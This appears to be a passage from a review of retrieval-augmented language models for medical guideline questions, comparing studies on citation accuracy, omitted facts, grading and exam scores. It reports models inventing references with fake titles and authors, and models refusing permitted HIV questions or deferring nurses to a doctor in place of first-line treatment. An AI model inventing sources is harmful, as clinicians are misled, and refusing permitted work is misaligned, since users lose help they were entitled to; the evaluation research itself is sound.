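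Both measures probably make the models look worse than they were. If three passages contain the same fact, a model that cites only one gets a recall of one third, even though one is enough. A passage also counts as "irrelevant" if it supports no must-have statement, even if it correctly supports a secondary point in the answer.

References to sources outside the 16 passages were a clearer fault, making up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. When Kim and colleagues looked for these outside sources online, they could not find 13% of those GPT-4o cited or 77% of those Llama cited. Many of the missing ones had invented titles or authors. A doctor could not tell the invented references from real ones by the reference list alone.

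Overall, the search missed many more of the needed facts than the two models lost when they chose which passages to cite. In the first version of the paper, the retrieved passages covered 33% of the needed facts, and the passages the models cited covered nearly ten percentage points less.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, attribute more of the failure to the models. They tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed the average score by only a point or two, though it lowered some smaller models' exam scores by more. They also selected 100 research questions for which every retriever had found enough information to answer. On these, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 41% without retrieval to 66% with passages from BM25, while Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 38% to 35%. Adding 20 unrelated documents lowered the scores,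 as other experiments with distractors would suggest.

This is good evidence that some models gain little from adequate passages, although a language model classified the passages as adequate, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how the models used them. Their scores also differ unexpectedly from those of Kim and colleagues. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% on questions from the MedMCQA exam set in one study and 52.8% in the other, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

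### Errors that came from the passages

With retrieval, the share of answers that were entirely factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. An answer failed this test if even one statement was false, and answers averaged about 20 statements. The accuracy of individual statements fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

GPT-4o's six-point drop is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. Some of that loss could be due to chance, because the models' settings introduced randomness into each answer and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true. The drop is stronger evidence that retrieval failed to improve factuality than that retrieval seriously harmed it.

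Kim and colleagues then looked at individual answers that had become less accurate. In one case, a patient's level of the hormone prolactin was 28 ng/mL, which GPT-4o called normal without retrieval. It called the level abnormal when the prompt included a retrieved passage that gave an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to this patient. The model made similar errors in the BMJ Best Practice test, where it applied rules meant for other patients.

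Another patient asked for the safest single dose of the painkiller Advil. GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard adult dose. Those studies had other purposes and did not establish it as the safest dose. In a third case, the question was how long "this year's flu" usually lasts. Both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but described the length of the flu season when the prompt included passages about past epidemics.

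The experts also compared the accuracy of statements according to the kind of source the model had cited.

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o: true | Llama: true |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Source not among the 16 passages | 96.4% | 85.0% |

These differences, including the eight-point gap for Llama, do not prove that irrelevant passages caused the additional errors. The search probably finds relevant passages more often for common, well-documented subjects, and a model is likely to be more accurate on those subjects anyway. The prolactin and flu cases are better evidence of cause, because the same model had answered correctly without the passages and its errors matched the passages' content.

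GPT-4o's 95.2% reflects a different problem. Most of these statements were true even though the cited passage supported none of the needed facts, so the model may have relied on its training and then added a citation. *RAG-X* (2026), a set of automatic tests that score the retriever and the model separately, found a 14% gap between how often medical systems seemed to succeed and how often the retrieved evidence supported that success. A test that checks only whether the answer is right would miss this problem, but a doctor who followed the citation would not find support for the answer.

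### Facts left out when the evidence was incomplete

In the first version of the paper, retrieval lowered the share of needed facts in the answers by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama. These averages combine gains and losses. The table separates them by grouping the facts according to what happened to their evidence. It uses the first version's figures and gives the share of needed facts that each model included.

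| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The most important result, in the last row, is that the models were less likely to mention a fact when the search found no evidence for it than when they had no passages at all. In the revised paper, Llama mentioned 46.7% of these facts without passages and 39.4% with them. Llama could supply some of these facts from its training, but left them out when the prompt contained passages about something else.

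Suppose a model has learned in training that patients who start belmorast need a potassium test. It mentions the test when asked about the 70-year-old woman without any guideline text. But if a search supplies the dosing sections and not the monitoring rule, the model writes a well-cited answer that covers only the dose. The sources are real and relevant, but the answer is less complete than it would have been without them.

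Only some rows of the table support conclusions about cause. The "not retrieved" row does, because the search finished before the model wrote anything, and the answer therefore could not affect which facts were in that row. The row compares the same facts with and without retrieval, so the drop is an effect of adding the passages and the instructions that came with them. It is less clear which feature of the passages caused the drop. They were incomplete, but they also made the prompt longer and contained distractors. Separating these causes would require giving the model the same number of passages with and without the missing fact.

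The other two rows are weaker evidence because they sort facts by whether the model cited the passage. Even if retrieval had no effect, this sorting could produce a difference. A model might include each fact 60% of the time by chance and cite the passage whenever it did. The "cited" facts would then appear in 100% of the answers with retrieval and 60% of those without, and the "not cited" facts would drop from 60% to zero. The real differences are much smaller, but the sorting probably explains some of the gain in the first row and the loss in the second. The rows show that citing is associated with completeness, but not that making a model cite more would make its answers more complete.

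Studies outside medicine have found similar losses. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that models answered some multi-step scientific questions correctly from training but wrongly after retrieval, at rates that varied between models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded an answer they had learned in training in more than 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, relevant or not. These studies concern wrong or abandoned answers to single questions, whereas the medical experts counted facts missing from longer answers, so the mechanism may differ.

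The prompt told both models that they could use the passages as references and also draw on outside sources, so these omissions were not caused by an instruction to use only the supplied text. Such an instruction would also produce omissions, and *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. When six models answered questions with no facts supplied, they averaged 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall if the prompt let them use their own knowledge, and 0.035 if it limited them to the supplied facts. This is an artificial case, since a working system would normally supply something.

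Guideline systems often use the strict instruction, as Lewis and colleagues did with NICE guidelines. But if the passages cover only 40.7% of the needed facts, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will leave out the other 59.3%. A developer who uses it needs much better coverage than this system achieved, or at least answers that list the parts of the question for which the search found nothing.

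### Rewriting the question and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues tried to repair the system in two places. The first change, query reformulation, has the model answer the question from its training, explaining its reasoning step by step. The system then searches with that explanation instead of the original question. This removes irrelevant details from long case descriptions and gives short questions medical terms that the passages are likely to contain.

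This could help with the belmorast question. If the model's draft mentions checking serum potassium, the search will include the words needed to find the monitoring rule. But the draft could leave out a detail that matters, such as the eGFR of 25. That detail would then be missing from the search, because the system does not include the original question. Kim and colleagues left the question out because, combined with the draft, it often exceeded the retriever's length limit.

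A draft answer that names the wrong disease can also lead the retriever to look for passages about that disease, which may then seem to confirm the error. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) proposes a method for building search queries designed to avoid passages that are likely to be misleading matches. This addresses part of the problem, but the system still has to anticipate which matches will mislead it.

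The second change is a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model answers. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' relevance labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs (16 passages for each of the 200 questions). The filter classifies each new passage by whether or not it contains supporting evidence.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 69.7% | 32.4% |
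| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on expert labels | 59.2% | 65.7% |

The trained filter was the best compromise. It would raise the share of relevant passages in the prompt from about 22% to 59%. If GPT-4o cited relevant and irrelevant passages at the same rates as before, its citation precision would rise from 41% to about 78%.

But the filter also discards about a third of the relevant passages. The belmorast answer needs three passages, and if the filter kept each with a probability of 0.657, independently of the others, the chance that all three survived would be

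$$0.657^3\approx0.28$$

A filter like this suits a question that one good passage can answer. If the answer is spread over several sections, the filter can discard facts that the retriever was supposed to supply, unless the search returns other passages with the same facts.

### Tests of the repair

The first version of the paper tested the repair on five sets of multiple-choice exam questions, with up to 500 questions from each. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with 16 passages.

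| Exam set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filter only | Reformulation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.6% |

Ordinary retrieval helped on three sets and hurt on two. With both changes, Llama did better than without retrieval on all five, although the gain on MMLU-Pro was too small to be significant. The paper's largest reported gain, 12 points on MedMCQA, came from trying six passage counts and picking the best one using the same questions that produced the score. With 16 passages, the gain was still a substantial 9.4 points.

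Replacing the retriever made less difference. Neither BM25 nor a newer embedding model was consistently better than MedCPT, and the repair also helped Llama with those retrievers. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) provides some independent support, since its best results on MedQA questions, using passages from textbooks, came from combining embedding search with query reformulation and reranking. Reranking is less drastic than filtering because it moves doubtful passages down the list instead of deleting them.

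GPT-4o gained less than Llama. The repair raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but not on the other three sets, where the model already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

The revised paper extends the evaluation to nine models, to cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and to dermatology records. The effects of retrieval varied with the model, the task, the collection and the retriever, and the two strongest models gained nothing from the repair. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, also found that retrieval helped stronger models less.

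Strong models may still need retrieval. Exam questions mostly cover established knowledge, which a strong model has probably learned in training. In the BMJ Best Practice test, the right text helped most where the advice had recently changed, and an exam set has few questions about recent changes.

Omissions were the main finding, and the better exam scores do not show that reformulation and filtering restore the facts that Llama left out. A model can choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question without mentioning the monitoring, exceptions or follow-up that a patient would need. To test whether the repaired system includes those facts, experts would have to check its written answers against the must-have statements, as they did for the original system.

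Kim and colleagues recommend that developers compare every RAG system with the same model without retrieval, using matched settings and questions typical of the system's intended use. They advise repeating the comparison whenever the model, retriever, collection or intended use changes. For a guideline system, the comparison would be most informative if it included the experts' list of needed facts, because an accurate, well-cited answer can still omit something the model would have mentioned without retrieval.

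## NICE and oral cancer guidelines: tests in which retrieval helped

Two studies of guideline systems tested language models with and without retrieved passages, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and both found clear gains with retrieval. One system searched 300 NICE guidelines, and the other searched a German guideline on oral cancer.

### Searching 300 NICE guidelines

In July 2025, Lewis and colleagues downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE and kept the 300 full clinical guidelines, excluding other types such as single-drug appraisals. They split the guidelines into 10,195 passages, mostly of 200 to 600 tokens. To search them, they combined rankings from BM25 and an embedding model, Voyage-3-Large, giving the embedding model's ranking five times as much weight. They then used a reranker to reorder the top 15 passages.

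The test of the search used questions written by GPT-4.1-Nano, one for each passage except those in sections such as lists of committee members. The table shows how often each method found the original passage for 7,901 of these questions.

| Search method | First place | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 61.5% | 92.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
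| Voyage-3-Large | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Voyage-3-Large and BM25 | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Voyage-3-Large and BM25, reranked | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The reranker put the right passage first much more often. But the system gave the model ten passages, and when the top ten were counted, Voyage-3-Large alone did almost as well as the full combination. A good embedding model and a fairly large *k* therefore account for most of the result.

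The Düsseldorf stroke study also used text-embedding-3-large, one of the embedding models tested on the NICE guidelines. The model found the right passage in the top five for 74.7% of the Düsseldorf questions and 92.4% of the NICE questions, although the NICE collection has 13 times as many passages. BM25 did about equally well in both studies (82.0% and 80.6%). Text damaged during extraction would probably have hurt both methods, so differences in language and passage length are likelier explanations. The NICE passages were in English and fairly short. The Düsseldorf passages were in German and probably up to 1,024 tokens long, so each vector had to represent more subjects.

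These recall figures are probably higher than a hospital would see. Every question came from a single passage, so the test has the same weakness as the German and Dutch ones. Lewis and colleagues also found that most failed searches involved questions that were not specific enough, and real users often ask such questions. Kucia (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions about a university faculty with 322 that students had written. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the generated ones, and retrieval setups that looked highly effective on the generated questions did substantially worse on the students'. Doctors may write more precisely than students, but the NICE test included no questions typed by users.

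### Answers with and without the NICE passages

For the answer test, Lewis and colleagues compiled 70 question-answer pairs by hand, drawing each answer from a single guideline. They do not report how many passages the answers needed, but their published examples draw on one recommendation or a few neighbouring ones. One example asks which tests to consider for adults with suspected thyroid disease. The answer is in recommendations 1.2.8 to 1.2.11 of the thyroid guideline, which could all fit in a single passage.

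The top ten retrieved passages contained everything in the reference answers. The top five contained 99.2% of it, so at least one answer apparently depended on a passage ranked below fifth. This task is much easier than the children's concussion questions, for which a complete answer probably needed about eight recommendations.

The main measure was faithfulness, the share of statements in an answer that a given text supports. GPT-4.1-Mini did the grading.

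| Model | Faithfulness without retrieval | Faithfulness with ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| O4-Mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 55.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 56.6% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |

The figures with retrieval show that the models almost never went beyond the supplied text, as their instructions required. The figures without retrieval are harder to interpret because the models had no supplied text and the paper does not say what the grader compared their answers with. If the grader used the passages retrieved for the same question, a true statement from another part of the guideline would count as unsupported. O4-Mini's 34.8% therefore does not mean that two-thirds of its statements were false, and its gain of 64.7 percentage points probably overstates how many false statements retrieval prevented.

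Claude Sonnet 4 also answered the questions with a web search limited to NICE's site, which raised its faithfulness to 88.3%. This increase was almost three-quarters of the gain it made with the purpose-built system. Much of the benefit therefore came simply from having NICE's text.

The grader found unsupported statements in only three of O4-Mini's 70 answers. Lewis and colleagues attribute the worst score, on the thyroid question, to a grading error. The guideline gives one instruction on a separate line below a list, and the grader treated it as applying only to the last item, children and young people.

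The other two look like real, if small, errors. One answer said to plan kidney and ureter scans before an operation, whereas the guideline specifies monitoring afterwards. The second used "offer" for mirror therapy after a stroke where NICE uses "consider", which turns a weak recommendation into a strong one.

### The same models with and without an oral cancer guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked 50 questions about Germany's 156-page guideline on oral cancer. Of these, 39 asked for a fact or for a recommendation and its grade. The other 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient.

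The first comparison was between a version of GPT-5 that had the guideline and other systems that did not. Three surgeons rated accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully in line with the guideline). GPT-5 with the guideline scored 3.80, and four open models without it scored between 2.54 and 2.86.

That comparison cannot show how much the guideline contributed, because GPT-5 might have done better than the open models without it. ConsensusGPT, which is also built on GPT-5 but searches the scientific literature, scored 3.50, and the difference from 3.80 was not statistically significant.

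Vollmer and colleagues then ran a sounder test, in which each model answered the questions once with retrieval and once without. Because the model's ability stays constant, the difference comes from the retrieved text. The search combined BM25 and embeddings, reranked the top 20 passages and supplied the best five, each about 400 tokens long. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers on the same scale.

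| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with hallucinations, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
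| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
| All five | | | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% |

These scores also show how misleading the first comparison was. The four open models averaged 3.66 without retrieval. The lead of GPT-5 with the guideline over those models divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{4.48-3.66}_{\text{total lead: }0.82}=\underbrace{(4.18-3.66)}_{\text{better model: }0.52}+\underbrace{(4.48-4.18)}_{\text{retrieval: }0.30}$$

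Nearly two-thirds of the lead came from using a better model. Comparing different models can also hide the benefit of retrieval. Mistral with retrieval scored only 0.16 points above GPT-5 without it, although retrieval had raised Mistral's score by 0.94 points.

### How far to trust the grades

The surgeons also rated the answers from the second test and found almost the same average gain, 0.61 points. Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations so that the surgeons wouldn't know which answers came from retrieval, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Their ratings may therefore reflect an expectation that retrieval helps. They also rated more generously than before, giving GPT-5 with the guideline 4.78 instead of 3.80.

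Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely more on the automated grader, which was given the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the model or condition that produced it. Its score was within one point of the surgeons' for 95.7% of answers. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because most scores were near the top of the scale and the surgeons may have been biased themselves. The grader could also have recognised retrieval-based answers by their style.

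The accuracy gain is unlikely to come from automated graders' tendency to favour long answers, because retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264. The gain was still 0.48 points after adjustment for length.

The fall in hallucinations, from 106 of 250 answers to 10, is the more convincing result because it is large and occurred in every model. An answer counted as containing a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up specific details. The prompt asked every model to give recommendation grades where possible, which encourages a model without the guideline to guess. Some of the 106 errors may therefore have been wrong grades, and the study does not report how many could have harmed a patient.

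The hallucination count also depends on how strictly the grader applies the definition. The surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers in the first comparison, while the automated grader flagged them in 36% in the second. The drop from 42% to 4% is meaningful because the same grader judged both conditions, but neither figure is a general error rate.

### Which models and questions benefited

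The weaker models gained the most, and with retrieval all five models scored within 0.14 points of each other. The scale may partly explain this, because a model that already scores above 4 has little room to improve. Aguzzi, Magnini and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots*, similarly found that retrieval helped newer small models such as Qwen3 less than some older ones, though they used only 21 test questions.

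The pattern was less clear when Vollmer and colleagues repeated their test with 25 more questions on the oral cancer guideline. DeepSeek and Mistral each gained 1.24 points, and even GPT-5 gained a significant 0.64. The average gain was 1.11 points, and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%. The researchers selected these questions from the guideline's recommendations, which probably made the answers easier to find in one place. Evidently, a strong model can also benefit if the questions ask for details it has not learned.

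Another test used 20 questions on a second German guideline, about jaw damage caused by drugs that slow bone loss. Accuracy rose by 1.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.29), and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%. This suggests the result does not depend on one document, but both guidelines come from the same specialty.

The reference answers came from the guideline that the system searched, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. The test is still useful for a hospital that wants answers to match a particular guideline, but it does not measure whether the advice is better for patients.

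Retrieval also left room for improvement. In an oracle condition, DeepSeek received the correct section directly and scored 4.96, compared with 4.44 when it had to rely on the search. Yet the search had a recall of 92% with five passages. If it missed the right section for 8% of questions, and each miss lowered a perfect 5 to the minimum of 1, the average loss would be

$$0.08\times(5-1)=0.32$$

The actual loss was 0.52 points, so missed sections cannot explain all of it. The search may have returned only part of a section, or the other passages may have distracted the model.

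Harder questions probably leave more room for such losses. Vollmer and colleagues rated difficulty partly by how many sections of the guideline a complete answer required. In the first comparison, GPT-5 with the guideline scored higher than the four open models by about 1.8 points on easy questions and 0.85 on hard ones. Only nine questions were easy, and the comparison mixes different models, so this is weak evidence that retrieval helps less when an answer is spread across several sections.

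### Faithfulness and completeness

The NICE study's best figures are for faithfulness, which cannot detect omissions. The study adapted its grading method from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), whose faithfulness score compares the answer only with the passages the model received. Completeness, or recall, compares the answer with what the guideline requires for that patient, including anything the search missed.

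Suppose the search for the belmorast question finds both dosing rules but not the monitoring rule. An answer that gives the reduced dose and explains that it replaces the usual one has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 2/3. If the model adds the potassium test from its training, completeness rises to 1 but faithfulness falls to 2/3, because no passage supports the test. The second answer is more useful to the doctor, but a developer who measured only faithfulness would prefer the first.

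If the search misses a needed fact, no answer can score 1 on both faithfulness and completeness. In the NICE answer test, the passages contained every needed fact, so a model could achieve both. To be complete, it still had to include all of them, which faithfulness does not measure. *MAM-AI* states this limit in its definition of faithfulness, which counts neither omissions nor refusals as unfaithful.

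In the NICE study, seven clinicians rated the answers that O4-Mini and GPT-4.1 gave with retrieval. O4-Mini had the higher faithfulness score, 99.5% against 99.3%, but the clinicians judged an average of three of its 70 answers unsafe, compared with one for GPT-4.1. Most of the unsafe answers left out information, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, rather than including invented information. The clinicians did not rate any answers written without retrieval, so we can't tell from their ratings whether retrieval made the advice safer.

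Other studies have also found that answers can be accurate but incomplete. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's statements were nearly always true when they cited a relevant passage. But in the revised paper, its answers included only 66.8% of the needed facts for which it had cited evidence. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* describes LiVersa, a retrieval system for liver disease whose answers specialists judged more accurate but less comprehensive than some from general-purpose models.

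The oral cancer study provides less evidence on completeness. Its accuracy scale accounts for omissions, since an answer that lacks key information can score only 3. But Vollmer and colleagues report separate completeness ratings only for the first comparison, in which GPT-5 with the guideline scored 4.13 and ConsensusGPT scored 4.22. They do not report whether retrieval made any one model's answers more complete.

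A system's answers can also be complete but unfaithful. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a test of public health questions, most models passed the completeness check on about 88% to 97% of answers, but the best model passed the faithfulness check on 64%. An answer failed the faithfulness check if it included guidance from the retrieved text that the question did not require. Es and colleagues would count such guidance as faithful, so scores under the two definitions are not comparable.

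Asking a second model whether anything is missing would not reliably catch omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had automated graders score correct notes of medical consultations and copies with one error. The graders gave the copy the lower score at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when it had an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing (guessing would give 0.5).

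Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission leaves no text for the grader to examine. Detection improved when the grader first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. For a guideline system, clinicians could list the needed facts in advance, so the grader would not have to work out what a complete answer should contain.

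## HIV and midwifery guidelines: tests in which retrieval lowered scores

The questions in the NICE and oral cancer studies came from the guidelines that the systems searched, so those guidelines always contained the answer. Three other studies used questions written independently of the documents. Retrieval lowered average scores in two of them and made almost no difference in the third.

### HIV questions answered with guideline excerpts

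Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, compiled HIVMedQA, a set of 63 open questions with answers checked by experts:

- 11 questions about basic facts, such as how HIV spreads
- 10 short questions about patients, adapted from the first step of the US medical licensing exam
- 21 detailed patient cases, adapted from the later steps
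- the same 21 cases with a misleading remark added, such as a mention of a recent patient with similar symptoms who had lung cancer

Llama 3.1 8B and Google's medical model MedGemma 27B answered questions with and without excerpts from US, European and World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. They answered each question five times. GPT-4o compared the answers with the reference answers and scored them from 0 to 5 on several scales. The patients were fictitious, and no doctor used the system in practice.

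| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | MedGemma 27B, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | 3.42 | 3.96 |
| Reasoning | 3.17 | 3.87 |
| Medical knowledge | 3.66 | 4.38 |

With the excerpts, both models scored slightly lower on all three scales.

The choice of documents explains part of this result. HIV guidelines mainly cover prevention, testing and treatment, but one question was about which types of cell HIV mainly infects, which is textbook biology. Another required calculating the negative predictive value of a screening test (the share of people with a negative result who do not have the disease). Better search could help little with questions like these, because there is no reason for the guidelines to contain the answers.

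### Refusals and answers from training

The prompt told the models to use the excerpts and, if these were insufficient, to say so and answer with their best medical judgement. Sometimes the models noted the gap and then answered from their training, but in other cases they noted it and declined to answer. One reply to the question about cell types said that the excerpts did not contain the information.

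Such a refusal probably wastes knowledge that the model has, since Llama without excerpts did better on the basic questions than on the patient cases. The refusals also went against the prompt, although another instruction may have encouraged them. For every answer, the models were told not to share false information if they did not know the answer, and a small model could easily treat "the excerpts do not cover this" as "I do not know".

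The grader gave lower scores to answers that concentrated on the excerpts. It marked one reply to the cell-type question as a "clear misunderstanding of the question" because the reply discussed the guideline text instead of answering. The lower score for a refusal is reasonable even though a doctor may want to know that the guidelines don't cover a subject, because a reply can report that gap and then answer from the model's training.

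No clinician rated the answers written with excerpts. Four clinicians checked GPT-4o's grading on nine answers, all from models outside the retrieval test. GPT-4o and the clinicians ranked the answers in a similar order, but GPT-4o's safety scores were 1.22 points higher on average. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues found no effect of retrieval on potential harm, but such a lenient grader could have missed one.

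### Questions dropped because of the model's reply

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues then removed the questions for which a model had stated that the guidelines lacked the necessary information. On the remaining questions, the excerpts had mixed effects on understanding, reasoning and knowledge:

| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Lower with retrieval | Lower with retrieval |
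| Short patient questions | Higher | Higher |
| Detailed patient cases | Higher | Lower |

They conclude that retrieval can help smaller models with complex questions when the search finds relevant text. This is plausible, and the weaker models also gained most in the oral cancer study. But the reanalysis is biased because it removes questions based on the model's reply, which is itself a result of retrieval, and so excludes many of the cases in which retrieval did harm.

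Suppose a model scores 4 on each of ten questions without retrieval. With excerpts, it scores 4.5 on six of them but refuses to answer the other four and scores 1 on each. Its average with retrieval is

$$\frac{6\times4.5+4\times1}{10}=3.1$$

Retrieval lowered the model's score by 0.9 points. If the researchers exclude the four questions the model refused to answer, it scores 4.5 with retrieval and 4 without, a gain of 0.5. A doctor using the system cannot exclude those questions, because nobody knows which ones the model will refuse until it replies.

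The selection can also make retrieval look worse. If a model fails to identify its excerpts as inadequate and answers badly, the question stays in the analysis. Llama and MedGemma may have identified inadequate excerpts at different rates, so the two columns of the table may cover different questions. That could explain some of the difference on the detailed cases.

The remaining questions may also differ from the ones the guidelines cover, because a model receives only the excerpts and may report that the guidelines lack a fact that the search failed to find. In a fairer analysis, clinicians would mark which questions the guidelines answer before the test, and both models would be scored on the same list. The result for all questions would still be the best measure of the whole system's performance.

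### An assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar

The questions in the second study were closer to the documents searched, but retrieval still lowered scores. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) describes test sets for an assistant that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device and searches 63,650 passages from 87 documents, including WHO and NICE guidelines, Tanzanian and Zanzibari protocols, and midwifery textbooks. It gives the best three to Gemma 4 E4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

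The results come from a companion preprint of June 2026, which *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) lists as withdrawn without giving a reason. The preprint's figures are therefore less reliable than the others in this section. It reports tests on benchmark questions, with answers graded by language models. A planned study with nurse-midwives did not take place because funding was delayed, so there are no results from real users.

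The main questions were 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya and about 1,200 conversations from HealthBench. To decide whether the collection could help with a question, a language model graded passages using Ren's formula:

$$\text{relevance}=\text{topic}\times(\text{content}+\text{guidance}+\text{density})$$

Topic is 1 if the passage addresses the question in the right clinical context and 0 if not. The other three terms run from 0 to 2. They measure how much clinical content the passage has, how specific its guidance is, and how much of it is useful for this question. Ren gives the example of a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid:

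- A footnote with the exact strengths of a substitute tablet scores 6.
- A dosing section half taken up by storage and supply scores 4.
- A note on encouraging women to take their tablets, with no dose, scores 2.
- A passage about cost scores 0.

If a passage scoring 3 or more out of 6 counts as relevant, the collection held a relevant passage for 96.5% of the Kenyan questions. But this figure comes from pooling the top 20 results of seven search methods, up to 140 passages per question, while the assistant's model receives three. On the Kenyan questions, the passages it received had an average score of 2.13, and only about 40% of them were relevant.

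The same search looked much better on questions that a model had written from single passages, with 78% of the top three results relevant. Generated questions had the same effect in other tests.

### A larger loss for a larger model

Each of the doctors' criteria in HealthBench has a number of points, which are negative for faults:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{sum of the points for all criteria met}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

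Suppose the criteria for the belmorast question give 6 points for the reduced dose and 4 for the potassium test, and subtract 5 for suggesting the full dose. An answer that gives only the reduced dose scores 6/10, or 0.6. If it also offers the full dose as an option, it scores 1/10, or 0.1. Scores can fall below zero, and the maximum is 1.

Retrieval lowered the HealthBench score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a related model with 33 billion. The first drop is negligible, but the second is substantial because models with about 30 billion parameters scored only about 0.26 without retrieval.

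Retrieval probably lowered the larger model's score because it led the model to leave out correct points it would otherwise have included. The model had learned many of the required facts in training, so the passages added little and could shift its answer towards what they covered. Kim and colleagues found this kind of loss when they counted individual facts. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only about 0.05 without retrieval, so it had fewer correct points to leave out.

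On the Kenyan cases, the questions closest to its intended use, retrieval hurt the small model more than the −0.01 suggests. Its answers included 32.8% of the key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. With an earlier prompt, the model told the nurse to consult a doctor, instead of giving first-line treatment, in about a third of cases. A new prompt reduced this to 3% and doubled the share of key facts from 13.9% to 27.9%, with retrieval on for both prompts.

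### Unused text or unhelpful text

Retrieval did not help the small model. The model may have failed to use useful text, or the text may have added little for these questions.

The preprint leans towards the first explanation, because a better search did not improve the answers. A new embedding model raised the share of relevant passages on the Kenyan questions from 27% to 40%, but with the earlier prompt the share of key facts in the answers stayed at about 12.5%.

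This evidence also fits the second explanation, because a passage can be relevant without containing the facts needed to answer the question. Section 4.2 of the belmorast guideline would probably get a high relevance score for the doctor's question, since it covers the subject and gives an exact dose. But it contains neither the reduced dose nor the potassium test. A search that returned more passages like it would get higher relevance scores without improving the answer.

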